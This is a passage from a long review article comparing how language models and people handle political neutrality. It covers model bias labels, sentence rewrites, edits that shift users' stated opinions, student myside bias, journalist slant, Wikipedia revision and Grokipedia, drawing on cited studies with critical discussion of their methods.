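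The comparison doesn't quite establish that. GPT-3.5 also labelled 60.5% of the left-leaning articles in one human-written collection as centrist, so it did not do this only with its own text. The 15% also comes from automatic methods, and the true share is unknown. When GPT-3.5 received a left, a centre and a right article about the same event for reference, its labels followed much the same pattern as those from one of the automatic methods. This suggests that the problem was more a lack of articles to compare against than an inability to compare them. Either way, a model with this tendency is a poor check on its own drafts.

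### Rewriting a slanted sentence

In the second half of *Seeing Like an AI*, GPT-4 rewrote 200 sentences that editors had found biased. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked for a rewrite either directly or after a written critique of the sentence, and with or without a reminder to change as little as possible. They then compared the words GPT-4 removed with the words the editors had removed.

| Prompt | Editor's removals that GPT-4 also made | GPT-4's removals that the editor also made |
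|---|---|---|
| Critique first | 89% | 29% |
| Critique first, with reminder | 82% | 36% |
| Direct | 77% | 37% |
| Direct, with reminder | 67% | 47% |

On average, GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that the editors removed, but only 37% of the words it removed were ones the editors had also removed. It was much better at finding the offending word than its labels would suggest, at least when told that there was one to find. It also changed far more than the editors did: leaving out common words such as "the", it added 8.0 words per sentence and removed 5.8, while editors added 1.4 and removed 2.4.

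One sentence began "Unfortunately, this language is rarely used by residents of Java" and went on to say this was especially because they thought it out of date. The editor removed "unfortunately" and left the rest alone. GPT-4's direct rewrite also dropped the word, but it changed "especially because" to "possibly because". The rewrite that followed a critique changed "rarely" to "less commonly" and replaced the residents' reason with "reflecting changes in linguistic preferences". Only "unfortunately" was slanted, so the other changes made the sentence vaguer without making it more neutral.

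Two of the researchers checked 48 rewrites and found no invented facts. The most common unnecessary additions were hedges and remarks about both sides. In a sentence about which operating systems support a feature, for example, GPT-4 added a warning that support can vary and that readers should check the documentation, although nobody disputes the matter on political or moral grounds. GPT-4 seems to have treated hedging as part of neutral prose, whether or not the claim was in doubt.

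Even so, 147 American crowdworkers tended to prefer GPT-4's corrections to an editor's. They saw an original sentence with both corrections, without being told which was which, and chose GPT-4's as more neutral about 70% of the time and as more fluent 61% of the time. In a smaller test that allowed ties, crowdworkers rated the two equally neutral in 21% of cases and still chose GPT-4's version more often than the editor's.

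Ashkinaze and colleagues think the extra polish influenced these choices, since GPT-4 also fixed grammar and awkward phrasing, and post-training rewards text that people like. Marking the changes may also have helped, because a version with more of them may have looked more thoroughly corrected. But sometimes GPT-4's version was better. For the herbal medicine clinic, the editor wrote "treats", while one of GPT-4's rewrites said "claims to treat".

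Wikipedia editors interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) said that model prose often breaks the site's neutrality rule by being overly positive or promotional. GPT-4 did this even while correcting a sentence for bias. An editor had deleted "noted" from "the noted photographer Mathew Brady", but one of GPT-4's versions described Brady as "widely recognized for his contributions to photography".

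### What professional news editors thought

News editors judge a rewrite by more than its neutrality. In *Pitfalls of Conversational LLMs on News Debiasing*, Baris Schlicht, Altiok and colleagues (2024) had two editors grade rewrites of 50 biased news sentences on five criteria. The rewrites came from three chatbots that are now old (Llama 2, ChatGPT and GPT-4) and, for comparison, from T5, a smaller model the researchers trained on Wikipedia editors' corrections. The table shows how often each model earned the top grade.

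| Criterion | T5 | Llama 2 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias removed | 34% | 86% | 84% | 62% |
| Facts kept | 78% | 16% | 38% | 24% |
| Meaning kept | 82% | 26% | 32% | 26% |
| Correct grammar | 46% | 90% | 98% | 88% |
| Author's style kept | 78% | 10% | 2% | 8% |

The chatbots removed most of the bias, but also a lot of other content. In one original sentence, state and local officials had "blind-sided the administration by opting in" to accepting refugees. GPT-4 changed this to say they had "chosen to accept refugees". "Blind-sided" is loaded, but it also conveys that the decision surprised the administration, which the rewrite left out. Replacing "blind-sided" with "surprised" would have kept that fact and removed the accusation.

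The researchers then asked the three chatbots to grade the rewrites by the same criteria. The chatbots' agreement with the editors was close to chance, with a Cohen's kappa between −0.05 and 0.20. The chatbots gave top marks for keeping the facts, where the editors had often given low ones. Fifty sentences are not enough to rank the chatbots, but the gap between the editors' grades for bias and for facts is too large to be due to chance.

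### Changing the words or the claim

In a newer experiment, *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) compared light and heavy rewriting of ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a left-leaning American news channel. They first allowed OpenAI's o3-mini only to replace charged words with milder ones, and then allowed it to rephrase the whole headline.

| Version | Headline |
|---|---|
| Original | "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate" |
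| Milder words | "Trump's new criticism of the Civil Rights Act is a permission to discriminate" |
| Rephrased | "Trump's recent stance on the Civil Rights Act viewed as permitting discrimination" |

The milder version contains the same accusation and is less accurate, because the article concerns an executive order, which is more than criticism. The rephrased version is more neutral because it presents the accusation as an opinion, but it omits whose opinion it is.

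The milder words had no detectable effect on how biased or trustworthy 176 conservative readers found the headlines. In a second group, conservatives rated the rephrased headlines 0.37 points more trustworthy on a seven-point scale, and liberals did not trust them any less. But the instructions for the rephrasing asked for "a conservative communication style", so the gain may come partly from appealing to one audience. Rephrasing also carried more risk of changing the facts. When other conservatives compared the rephrased headlines with the originals, they judged that a factual claim had changed 38% of the time, against 24% for the milder words.

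Models greatly overestimated how much the lighter rewrite would reduce perceived bias. Feroz and Kunst had o3-mini answer as each of the 176 conservatives, using that person's age, gender, race and attitudes. These simulated readers rated the milder headlines 0.44 points less biased, while the real readers' ratings changed by only 0.09 points, which could easily have been chance. Five other models, including GPT-5, also overestimated the effect. Real conservatives did notice a small improvement when they saw both versions side by side, rating the bias of the rewrite at 59.4 out of 100 and the original at 63.1. Ordinary readers see only one version, so side-by-side tests, including the one in which crowdworkers preferred GPT-4's edits, probably exaggerate how much a rewrite changes readers' impressions.

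Most tests of rewriting also give the model only slanted text, so they can't show whether it would leave a neutral sentence alone. *UnBias-Plus* (2026) presents a tool that marks slanted phrases, explains them and suggests replacements. It tests the tool on 175 biased and 175 unbiased news samples, and scores it on avoiding needless edits. The unbiased samples are a useful addition, but the main judge of the rewrites is GPT-4o mini, which was among the models that overestimated the effect of the milder headlines.

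## What models do to other people's opinions

People also ask models to help them express their own opinions, by writing an essay or improving a post. Most of them presumably want the opinion to stay the same. Several studies from 2026 tested whether it does, and their results seem to conflict. In some, the model's help made opinions more neutral, and in others it made them stronger.

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing a mild tone with a moderate stance. Politeness and hedging can soften a text without changing its position. "With great respect for those who disagree, I think we should abolish the minimum wage" takes an extreme stance in a mild tone, while "Only a fool could oppose a small rise" is harsh but moderate.

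### Essays about money and happiness

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 people to write without a model and let the other 55 use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. Twenty-eight of those 55 either didn't use it or used it lightly, for example to find arguments or get comments on a draft. The other 27 had it generate much of their text. GPT-4o then classified each essay as arguing that money leads to happiness, arguing that it doesn't, or staying neutral.

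Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among the heavy users than among the people who wrote without a model. This is a relative increase, so if 40% of the people without a model wrote neutral essays, about 68% of the heavy users would have.

The experiment gives only weak evidence that the model caused the increase. Access was assigned at random, but participants chose how much to use the model, and those without a firm view may have been more willing to let it write for them. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem. If the light users wrote neutral essays as often as the control group did, the increase across all 55 would be about 34%.

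Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the heavy users' essays fail to convey their actual opinions. But the questionnaire before the task covered attitudes to AI and writing habits, not money, so the essays can't be compared with what the users thought beforehand. The heavy users did rate their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, although they were about as satisfied with them as other participants were with theirs.

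People can also answer the question conditionally. One participant who had no model argued that money brings happiness when it pays for needs such as food and shelter, but not when people spend it to look wealthy. A light user pasted in a draft that already said the answer may depend on other things in a person's life, and the finished essay ended on the same thought. The moderation came from the writer in those two cases, but in another it came from the model. A participant asked how money leads to happiness, which assumes that it does, and GPT-4o-mini called the relationship "complex and multifaceted" before listing seven ways money helps. That participant still wrote an essay in favour, but someone who copied the reply would have copied its caution too.

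### Essays for a newspaper debate

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared human essays with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The human essays came mainly from Room for Debate, a former *New York Times* feature in which several invited contributors answered the same question. The models received only the question. For the 97 debates with two clear sides, another model labelled each essay's stance. The middle row of the table is calculated from the published figures.

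| Stance | Human essays | Model essays |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly for or against | 76.1% | 63.4% |
| Weakly for or against | 16.7% | 27.2% |
| Neutral | 7.2% | 9.4% |

The models still took a side about nine times in ten. Most of the difference is in how strongly they supported or opposed a position, and only about two points of it come from true neutrality. The stance labels are therefore important, but the check on them was small. One researcher labelled 20 essays and agreed with the model on 70% of them.

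The human contributors were also unusual, because an editor putting together a debate looks for people with firm views. The models may therefore be milder than newspaper contributors without being milder than the public. Nobody in this study wrote with a model's help, so it can't show how such help affects a person's opinion.

The models differed from people much more in the variety of their arguments. Kim and colleagues counted an essay's main argument as unique if it did not substantially overlap with any other in a sample of up to five from the same debate. 65.3% of the human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping the hygiene that prevents disease and giving up on total sterility. Two of the nine human contributors took that middle position. Others wrote about the need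 for better hand washing, cultural differences in hygiene and the religious meaning of purification.

The figure of 3.4% exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the researchers reduced each model's essays to one representative argument while counting every human contributor separately. But five companies' models still chose nearly the same argument in almost every debate. When the researchers asked each model for a varied set of essays, between 45% and 82% of its arguments were unique, although a typical model still found only about half of the human ones. Asking for variety also balanced the sides, with the varied essays supporting the proposition about as often as the human essays did (49.6% and 49.7%). It did not make the models much firmer, as only 66.4% of the varied essays took a strong stance.

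The supporting arguments differed too. On cybersecurity, a human contributor recommended complex passwords and frequent software updates, while one model wrote that the damage from a breach extends far beyond the company responsible. Few people would object to the model's point, but it doesn't commit the writer to anything.

### Improving a finished text

Models behave differently when the user supplies the opinion. For *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine models improve short Twitter posts on six contested topics and draft posts from one-sentence arguments on eight. They told the models to keep the user's voice and meaning. Five classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with texts that people had already labelled.

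In one post, a feminist wrote sarcastically that wanting a better world for everyone made her ugly. Llama 3.1 8B turned this into a statement that she was "unapologetically beautiful" and proud to stand up for equality. The score rose from 0.704 to 0.965.

The score measures how confident the classifiers are that a text is in favour, not how extreme the opinion is, so the change doesn't necessarily mean that the model made a mild opinion strong. The author was a feminist in both versions. The model removed the sarcasm and stated her view openly, and this alone would make a classifier more confident.

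But clearer writing can't explain the overall pattern. Tsirtsis and colleagues used similar numbers of posts from each side where they could. If the models had only made each opinion clearer, supporters' scores would have risen and opponents' scores would have fallen, leaving an average change close to zero. Instead, the average moved in one direction on most topics. Google's Gemma 3 12B, for instance, moved posts towards feminism and against atheism.

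In some posts, the opinion even reversed. The main analysis excludes these posts, reasonably assuming that few people would publish something that contradicts their own views, but the paper reports how often this happened, and the table shows the rates for two models. The last two topics in the table come from the drafting task.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: against to for | Gemma 3 12B: for to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for to against |
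|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 61% | 0.4% | 19% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 57% | 6% | 15% | 0.6% |
| Atheism | 1% | 19% | 4% | 2% |
| Minimum wage | 10% | 2% | 8% | 1% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 22% | 2% | 11% |

Classifier errors inflate these rates, especially on feminism, where the classifiers were right about human posts only 82% of the time. But some reversals are obvious to any reader. Llama 3.1 8B changed a post that called abortion murder into one with the hashtag "#ProChoice". Other reversals seem to come from misread sarcasm. One post expressed mock alarm about melting ice and ended with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax, and a small Ministral model treated the alarm as sincere. GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model of the nine, reversed a post's position much less often than Gemma on most topics, so better models may make fewer of these mistakes.

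This design supports a causal claim about the texts, since the only thing that happened between the two versions was the model's edit. It doesn't show what happens to public opinion. For that, Tsirtsis and colleagues used a mathematical model in which people repeatedly combine the opinion they started with and the edited opinions they see from others. In its simplest form, everyone is equally stubborn, influence is evenly spread, and each edit moves an opinion a fixed fraction of the way towards one point. Then:

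final shift in average opinion = shift from one round of edits × (1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ)s)

Here λ is the weight people give to their starting opinion and s is the fraction by which an edit moves a text. With λ = 0.3 and s = 0.2, the final shift is 0.7 ÷ 0.44, or about 1.6 times the first one. In simulations on a real network of about 81,000 Twitter users, the shift grew by a factor of up to 8.9. These results follow from the assumption that people take edited posts at face value and keep adjusting to them, and nobody has measured such an effect on a real platform.

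Models can also shift the opinions expressed in longer texts. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, and had three models revise them using an expert's comments. The students' own revisions were small and went in many directions, while the models made larger changes that moved the essays in a common direction, which the researchers describe as support for the technology. One student had written that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks and that "perhaps" America was not ready. Claude Haiku, asked to fix the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits and dropped the "perhaps".

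Abdulhai and colleagues say that even minimal edits changed the meaning, but their prompt for minimal edits asked for a full rewrite at a similar length. The grammar prompt asked only for grammar edits, but by one measure those edits changed the essays about three times as much when the model also received the expert's comments, many of which concerned content. Some of the changes that appear to go beyond the prompt may therefore be attempts to follow the expert's comments.

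### The same writers with and without a model

The best evidence on tone and stance comes from *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that compared people with themselves. Its main study included 1,501 British adults. Each person gave their view on three political propositions as a rating from 0 to 100, as bullet points and as a paragraph. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote a new paragraph from one of these, and the person edited it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people judged the paragraphs without being told that a model might be involved.

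| How the writer or text seemed, 0 to 100 | Change with a model's help |
|---|---|
| Extreme in political opinion | +4.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Angry | −3.7 |
| Disgusted | −3.5 |

The same paragraphs seemed friendlier and less angry but also more extreme, so a model can soften an opinion's tone while strengthening its stance. Anyone who judged these texts by their tone would have mistaken them for more moderate ones. By contrast, in the tests described earlier, models given centrist instructions weakened their answers but mostly stayed on the same side.

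The researchers chose the model and its input at random and had both versions from each writer, so this is strong evidence that the model's involvement changed readers' impressions. Whether the model distorted anyone's opinion is less clear, because the baseline is the writer's own paragraph, which may have expressed the opinion badly. Writers preferred the model's version 63% of the time, and about half of those times they said it reflected their opinion better. Perceived extremity also rose with perceived confidence (a correlation of 0.60) and clarity (0.52), so readers may partly infer a strong opinion from confident prose, much as the classifiers did with the feminist's post.

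Most writers said they would not want a model to make them seem more extreme, but they edited its text only 23% of the time. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance made no reliable difference.

A follow-up with 7,996 readers measured persuasion directly. People rated their agreement with a proposition, read a paragraph about it and rated their agreement again. The model-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further on the 100-point scale than the human ones. The advantage was 2.87 points where the model had changed readers' impressions most, and close to zero where it had changed them little. Röttger and colleagues link the extra persuasion to the distortion. But the model changed weak human paragraphs most, so the larger advantage may reflect how unpersuasive those paragraphs were.

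### Political comments after ChatGPT's release

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, looked for similar changes outside the laboratory. They collected 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, the largest political forum on Reddit, and compared the three months before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022 with the three months after. To remove seasonal patterns, they subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier.

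They measured slant from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by counting phrases that Democrats or Republicans favoured in Congress, such as "gun violence" or "illegal immigrants". After the release, comments by liberal-leaning authors moved 0.003 to the left and those by conservative-leaning authors moved 0.003 to the right. Most comments score close to zero, so even this small change would move a typical comment into the most slanted 30% on its side. Hostility and toxicity fell slightly in both groups, but anger, fear, surprise and sadness barely changed.

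These changes are hard to attribute to ChatGPT. The United States held midterm elections three weeks before ChatGPT's release and none the year before, and arguments may become less hostile after a campaign. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with false release dates and found no earlier growth in polarisation. That result is better evidence that ChatGPT affected slant than that it affected hostility.

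They also had to guess which comments involved a model. Their detector gave the average comment a 28.6% probability of human authorship, even though about three quarters of the study period was before ChatGPT existed. It therefore gave many human comments a low probability of being human, which makes it a poor way to identify who used ChatGPT.

Slant grew mainly among less active commenters, whose comments also became longer and more predictable, as would be expected if they had started using a model. But longer comments are more likely to contain one of the listed phrases, so length may explain part of the increase. The fall in hostility was clearer among the most active commenters and also appeared in comments that the detector classed as human. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite model-assisted comments changed the forum's norms. Three months is a short time for such a change, and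 a calmer period after the election would explain the fall just as well.

### Why some opinions become milder and others stronger

The difference between tone and stance can explain the British experiment, and the Reddit comments if ChatGPT did affect them. It can explain at most part of the gap in the essays on money and the newspaper debates. The judges there labelled stance, but a judge may label a firm position "weak" if the writer hedges it.

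Length is another possible explanation, but it doesn't fit all the results. A post of two or three sentences has little room for the other side, as in the Washington Post's thirty-word test. But the British paragraphs ran to 100 words or more and still seemed more extreme, and the essays on self-driving cars moved towards one side despite having plenty of room for both.

The model's input seems to matter more. In the newspaper debates it received only a question, and its essays took weaker stances than people's did. Some of the heavy users in the money experiment probably also gave it little more than the question. In the British experiment it received the writer's view, and it stated that view more clearly and confidently than the writer had. A bare rating produced larger changes than a full paragraph did. On this account, unwanted neutrality is mostly a model's default answer presented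 as a person's own.

This doesn't explain why models moved finished posts towards a particular side. To explain that, we have to suppose that they also pull texts towards what they usually write. The British results fit this idea, as do the common direction of the revised student essays and the unnecessary hedges GPT-4 added when rewriting Wikipedia sentences. In the British results, help from a model raised perceived confidence by 18.3 points for writers who had seemed unsure and by only 2.6 for those who had seemed confident. But a model's usual way of writing is not simply its own opinion. Across models and topics, Tsirtsis and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.41) between the opinion a model stated when asked and the direction of its edits. For example, the models spoke favourably of atheism but tended to edit texts against it.

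One more condition in the British experiment would help distinguish between these explanations. The researchers already recorded each person's opinion and varied what the model received. If they also gave some models only the proposition, without the writer's view, they could see whether people accept a neutral paragraph as their own or edit their opinion back in.

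## How well people write neutrally

A model that ignores one side of a debate has done badly only if a person with the same task would have done better. How well a person would do depends heavily on the conditions they write under. A student writes an essay alone, a reporter works with editors and a house style, and a Wikipedia article can have hundreds of authors. So there is no single human standard for a model to meet.

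### Students who leave out the other side

Psychologists call the tendency to ignore evidence against one's own position "myside bias." *The locus of the myside bias in written argumentation* (Wolfe and Britt, 2008) counts an essay as biased only if it never mentions the other side. An essay that mentions an opposing argument just to call it nonsense doesn't count as biased. This standard is much easier to meet than neutrality, but many students still don't meet it.

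In Wolfe and Britt's first experiment, 86 psychology students wrote about a proposal to make everyone at their university take two years of mathematics. All but two of the students opposed it. The researchers told each student which side to argue and provided 16 short web pages, eight for each side. They let half the students read as much or as little as they liked, and told the other half to read enough on both sides for a balanced understanding. The table shows how many essays left out the other side.

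| Side the student had to argue | Free to read anything | Told to read both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Against the requirement (nearly everyone's own view) | 56% | 11% |
| For the requirement | 43% | 43% |
| All students | 50% | 28% |

All but one of the students opened at least one page from the opposing side, and on average they opened at least six of the eight, so the problem wasn't a lack of reading, which is what the instruction was about. The students differed more in what they put in their notes. Of those whose notes contained nothing from the other side, 79% wrote a one-sided essay, compared with 35% of the rest.

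Personal belief doesn't explain the omissions either, because students who argued against their own view left out the other side about as often as those who argued for their own. Wolfe and Britt think the cause is a mistaken idea of what a good argument is. This fits the finding that 72% of students who agreed that a good argument includes the other side included it, compared with 48% of those who didn't agree. The groups in the table have only about 20 students each, so the overall fall from 50% to 28% is more reliable than the contrast between the two sides.

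In a second experiment, a more direct instruction did not reduce the share of one-sided essays, which was about a third with or without it. The 84 students wrote with a booklet of the same 16 arguments in front of them, and some first read a paragraph that told them to include the other side and explained how to rebut it or concede a point. Wolfe and Britt suggest that the booklet's title, "Arguments Pro and Con", had already reminded the students who could benefit from a reminder.

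Another paragraph urged students to go beyond listing facts and never mentioned the other side. Among students who did well on reasoning questions from a law school admission test, it raised the share who included the other side from 45% to 71%. Among those who did badly, it lowered the share from 90% to 57%. Nobody predicted this, and it may not hold up in a larger sample, but it resembles Kotte's finding that the same change of prompt pushed two small models' labels in opposite directions.

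Professional writers do better on this measure. In earlier research on 35 published essays, Wolfe and Britt found the other side in all the *USA Today* editorials, 93% of a set of longer prize-winning essays and 70% of the short pieces that *USA Today* printed in reply. Most of these writers raised an opposing argument in order to rebut it, and fewer than 5% conceded a point without a rebuttal. This is good persuasive writing, but nearly all of it would score well away from 3 on the stance scale.

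### The scarcity of neutral text

People rarely publish neutral opinions, as researchers found when they collected text to train and test programs that detect stance. For *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) had at least eight people label each of more than 4,000 tweets on five subjects, including atheism and the legalisation of abortion. The annotators could label the tweet's author as for, against or neutral, or say that the tweet gave no clue. They were told to choose "neutral" only if something in the tweet suggested neutrality, as in "Hillary Clinton has some strengths and some weaknesses." Fewer than 1% of the tweets met this standard, so the researchers merged "neutral" and "no clue" into one label, "neither".

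The way the tweets were chosen lowered this figure. They were found by searching for hashtags, with the aim of collecting equal numbers with supportive, hostile and ambiguous hashtags, so most of the people tweeting had announced a side. But even if every neutral tweet came from the ambiguous third, only about 3% of that third would be neutral.

Allaway and McKeown (2020), in *Zero-Shot Stance Detection*, had the same difficulty with comments from Room for Debate, the newspaper feature that also supplied Kim and colleagues' human essays. Their annotators produced only 350 neutral examples, partly because the comments came from an older collection that had no neutral category. To get more, Allaway and McKeown paired comments with topics they did not discuss and labelled the pairs neutral. For example, they paired a comment praising medical websites with the topic "home schoolers". The finished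 collection has 23,525 examples, of which 3,984 are neutral, and at least nine in ten of the neutral ones were made this way.

A comment about medical websites expresses neither true nor conflicting neutrality about home schooling, since its author wasn't thinking about home schooling. A program trained on such examples mostly learns to detect off-topic text, so it could score well on the neutral class and still fail to classify a balanced essay correctly.

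Neither collection shows that people can't write neutrally, because nobody had asked the writers to be neutral, and someone without a strong view on abortion has little reason to tweet about it. News reporters are a better test because many of them are supposed to keep their opinions out of their work.

### Reporters who change newspapers

In a 2013 survey, 28% of American journalists identified as Democrats and 7% as Republicans. Many readers suspect that this slants the news, but their suspicion is hard to check because liberal reporters may choose to work for liberal newspapers. *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News* (Boxell, Conway and Longuet-Marx, 2026) separated the reporter's effect from the newspaper's by following reporters who changed jobs.

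To measure slant, they first trained RoBERTa, a fairly small language model, to predict from a news article's text whether a Democrat or a Republican had shared it. The training data was 182,538 articles that politicians had shared on Twitter. They then applied the model to more than 9 million articles that 279 American newspapers published between 2013 and 2018. They also checked its scores against people's ratings of other political articles. Of the articles that people considered clearly partisan, the model put over 70% on the same side as the raters did.

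The main test uses reporters who wrote at least five articles in a row for one newspaper and then at least five in a row for another. When they switched, the slant of their articles moved by 77% of the gap between the two papers' averages. It would have moved by the whole gap if slant came entirely from the newspaper, and not at all if it came entirely from the reporter. The shift shows up in the first article for the new employer.

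The other 23% can't be attributed to reporters' politics alone, because reporters also take their contacts, specialist subjects and writing habits with them. The measured shift is probably too small, because a newspaper's average slant is only a rough guide to what it wants from a particular recruit.

Boxell and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in slant between articles is due to journalists. Their preferred model, which accounts for how reporters and newspapers choose each other, gives 10%. A simpler breakdown gives 8% for journalists, 20% for newspapers and 7% for like-minded reporters and newspapers pairing up. Most of the variation is between articles by the same journalist at the same paper. When the researchers simulated a workforce with equal numbers of Democrats, Republicans and non-partisans, the average article became more conservative by just 0.04 standard deviations.

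These results concern where slant comes from. They don't show how much of it there is, because the scale has no point that represents neutral coverage. A reporter who adapts to a partisan newspaper has become more slanted. The data also can't distinguish between reporters writing differently and editors rewriting their copy or assigning them different stories. Imitation of colleagues is an unlikely explanation, because it would take time and the change was fast.

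The study suggests that a newspaper article is a poor guide to what one person can do. Such an article is a reasonable standard for a model with a detailed system prompt and someone to check its work. It is fairer to compare a single unchecked answer with what a person writes alone.

### How Wikipedia's rule works

Wikipedia relies even less on the neutrality of individual writers. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*, a guide written mainly by staff of the foundation that hosts the site, describes neutrality as the cumulative effect of many edits, any one of which may be slanted. Editors have to avoid biased language, which includes presenting opinions as facts or facts as opinions ("Scientists believe that the Earth is round"). They also have to give each view "due weight", or space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources.

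The sources themselves can be biased. A government's press release, for example, is one-sided but may be a reliable source for the government's position. Under the rule, editors covering a contested question are supposed to describe the dispute, including the criticism each side makes, and leave it unresolved rather than take a middle position.

When Wikipedia editors think an article breaks the site's neutrality rule, they can tag its neutrality as disputed. *Mind Your POV* (Pavalanathan, Han and Eisenstein, 2018) examined nearly 7,500 disputed articles with 2.7 million revisions. It counted words from lists associated with biased language and compared the trend before and after each article's first tag. By several of these lists, biased language fell significantly after the tag. Some of the fall might have happened anyway, because editors probably add a tag when an article is at its worst.

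After another editor corrected their text for neutrality, Wikipedia contributors went on using words from most of the word lists as often as before, including those on Wikipedia's own list of "words to watch". Discussing the correction with them made no difference. Wikipedia's articles improve because other people fix them, and very little because contributors learn to write more neutrally.

One of the word lists consists of hedges, so Pavalanathan and colleagues counted hedges as a possible sign of bias. GPT-4, however, kept adding hedges to Wikipedia sentences to make the sentences neutral.

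This process depends on who edits. *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Evans and colleagues, 2017) reports that Wikipedia teams with a balance of liberal and conservative editors produced better articles than politically uniform teams. The effect was strongest for political articles but also appeared in science articles. The balanced teams had longer and more constructive arguments on discussion pages and appealed to Wikipedia's policies more often. The researchers inferred editors' politics from the articles they worked on, and measured article quality, which is broader than neutrality.

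Without such a mix, one political group can dominate a Wikipedia that anyone can edit, as far-right nationalists did with the Croatian edition for most of the 2010s. By contrast, *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) describes political disagreement among editors as a strength of the Serbian edition, because they have to argue until they reach an article that presents several points of view.

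### Revision and slant

If having many editors makes an article neutral, articles should lose their slant as people revise them. Greenstein and Zhu (2012), in *Collective Intelligence and Neutral Point of View*, tested this on articles about American politics. Like Wang and colleagues, they measured slant by counting partisan phrases from Congress. They used 1,000 phrases, and 28,382 of the 70,668 articles contained at least one.

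As expected, articles with more contributors were closer to neutral, but most articles had few contributors and most barely changed. The paper's main figure, that 68% of articles had the same slant in their first and last versions, overstates the stability because it includes articles that never contained any of the phrases and so had no measurable slant. The 12,902 articles with a measurable slant in both versions are more informative, and only 9% of them switched sides.

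Wikipedia as a whole still became more balanced, with its average slant falling from 0.18 towards the Democrats in 2003 to 0.07 in 2010. In *Is Wikipedia Biased?* (2012), Greenstein and Zhu attribute this mainly to new articles with the opposite slant, and only slightly to revision. Opposite slants partly cancelled out in the average, as they can in a model's average score. The average article in 2010 was still 0.21 from neutral in one direction or the other. Giving more weight to heavily revised articles lowers that figure to about 0.14, which is probably closer to what readers see, since popular articles are edited the most.

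Greenstein and Zhu later compared Wikipedia with the *Encyclopædia Britannica*, whose articles come from experts and professional editors. *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (2018) covers 3,918 pairs of articles on the same political subjects. The Wikipedia articles leaned further towards the Democrats and were further from neutral overall. They were also more than twice as long, averaging 4,113 words to *Britannica*'s 1,778, and a longer article has more chances to include one of the phrases used to measure bias. Per word, Wikipedia was slightly less biased than *Britannica*.

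Heavy revision closed the gap between the two encyclopedias, but Greenstein and Zhu calculate that the average Wikipedia article in the sample had not been revised enough to do so, even after 1,924 revisions by 839 people. Doubling the number of revisions reduced an article's bias by about 0.01, while doubling its length added about 0.02. On those figures, an article that doubles in both revisions and length becomes slightly more slanted.

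Counting phrases is a crude way to measure neutrality. "Civil rights" counts as a Democratic phrase, though an article on the history of civil rights can hardly avoid it. The two encyclopedias cover the same subjects, which removes much of this problem, and the comparison gave similar results with only the 638 phrases that have a natural substitute, such as "estate tax" for "death tax". But an article that gave only one party's arguments in plain words would still look neutral, so these studies measure wording better than due weight.

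### Wikipedia and Grokipedia

xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its Grok model, in October 2025. It allows a rare comparison between human-written and model-written articles on the same subjects. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* covers 1,394 pairs of articles about people who served in governments around the world between 2016 and 2023. Four models used the same eight-part definition of neutrality to rate every article on a scale from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour. The table shows how many articles each model rated neutral.

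| Judge | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15% | 35% |
| Grok 4 | 66% | 70% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 90% |
| Average | 61% | 70% |

On average, the judges rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7% of Wikipedia's as biased. Those percentages mean little on their own, because Claude's standard was much stricter than DeepSeek's. The ranking is more informative because all four judges, including the model that wrote Grokipedia, rated Wikipedia as more neutral.

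Most of the bias in both encyclopedias was favourable. Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians from parties on the economic right and less favourable to those from socially liberal parties. Wikipedia's were somewhat more favourable to politicians from parties that support gay rights and immigration, with no reliable difference by the party's economic position.

Most ratings stayed the same when the researchers removed the definition, which largely answers the objection that it comes from Wikipedia's own rule. A deeper objection is that models are trained on a lot of Wikipedia text and may rate prose as neutral because it resembles Wikipedia's. Nobody has compared these ratings with people's, so this remains possible.

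Even if the ratings are right, they don't show that people write more neutrally than models. Grokipedia took much of its material from Wikipedia, so its articles are partly human work. People who disagree with each other have spent years correcting Wikipedia's articles. xAI promoted Grokipedia as a corrective to Wikipedia's supposed left-wing bias, which may have influenced how it instructed the model. Another company's model, or the same one with different instructions, could do better or worse.

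### What the comparisons with models can support

No published experiment appears to have given people and models the same instruction to write a neutral text on a contested question. The nearest substitutes all differ from such an experiment in some important way.

| Comparison | What people and models had in common | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | The slanted sentence to correct | Editors worked on whole articles, without the researchers' prompts |
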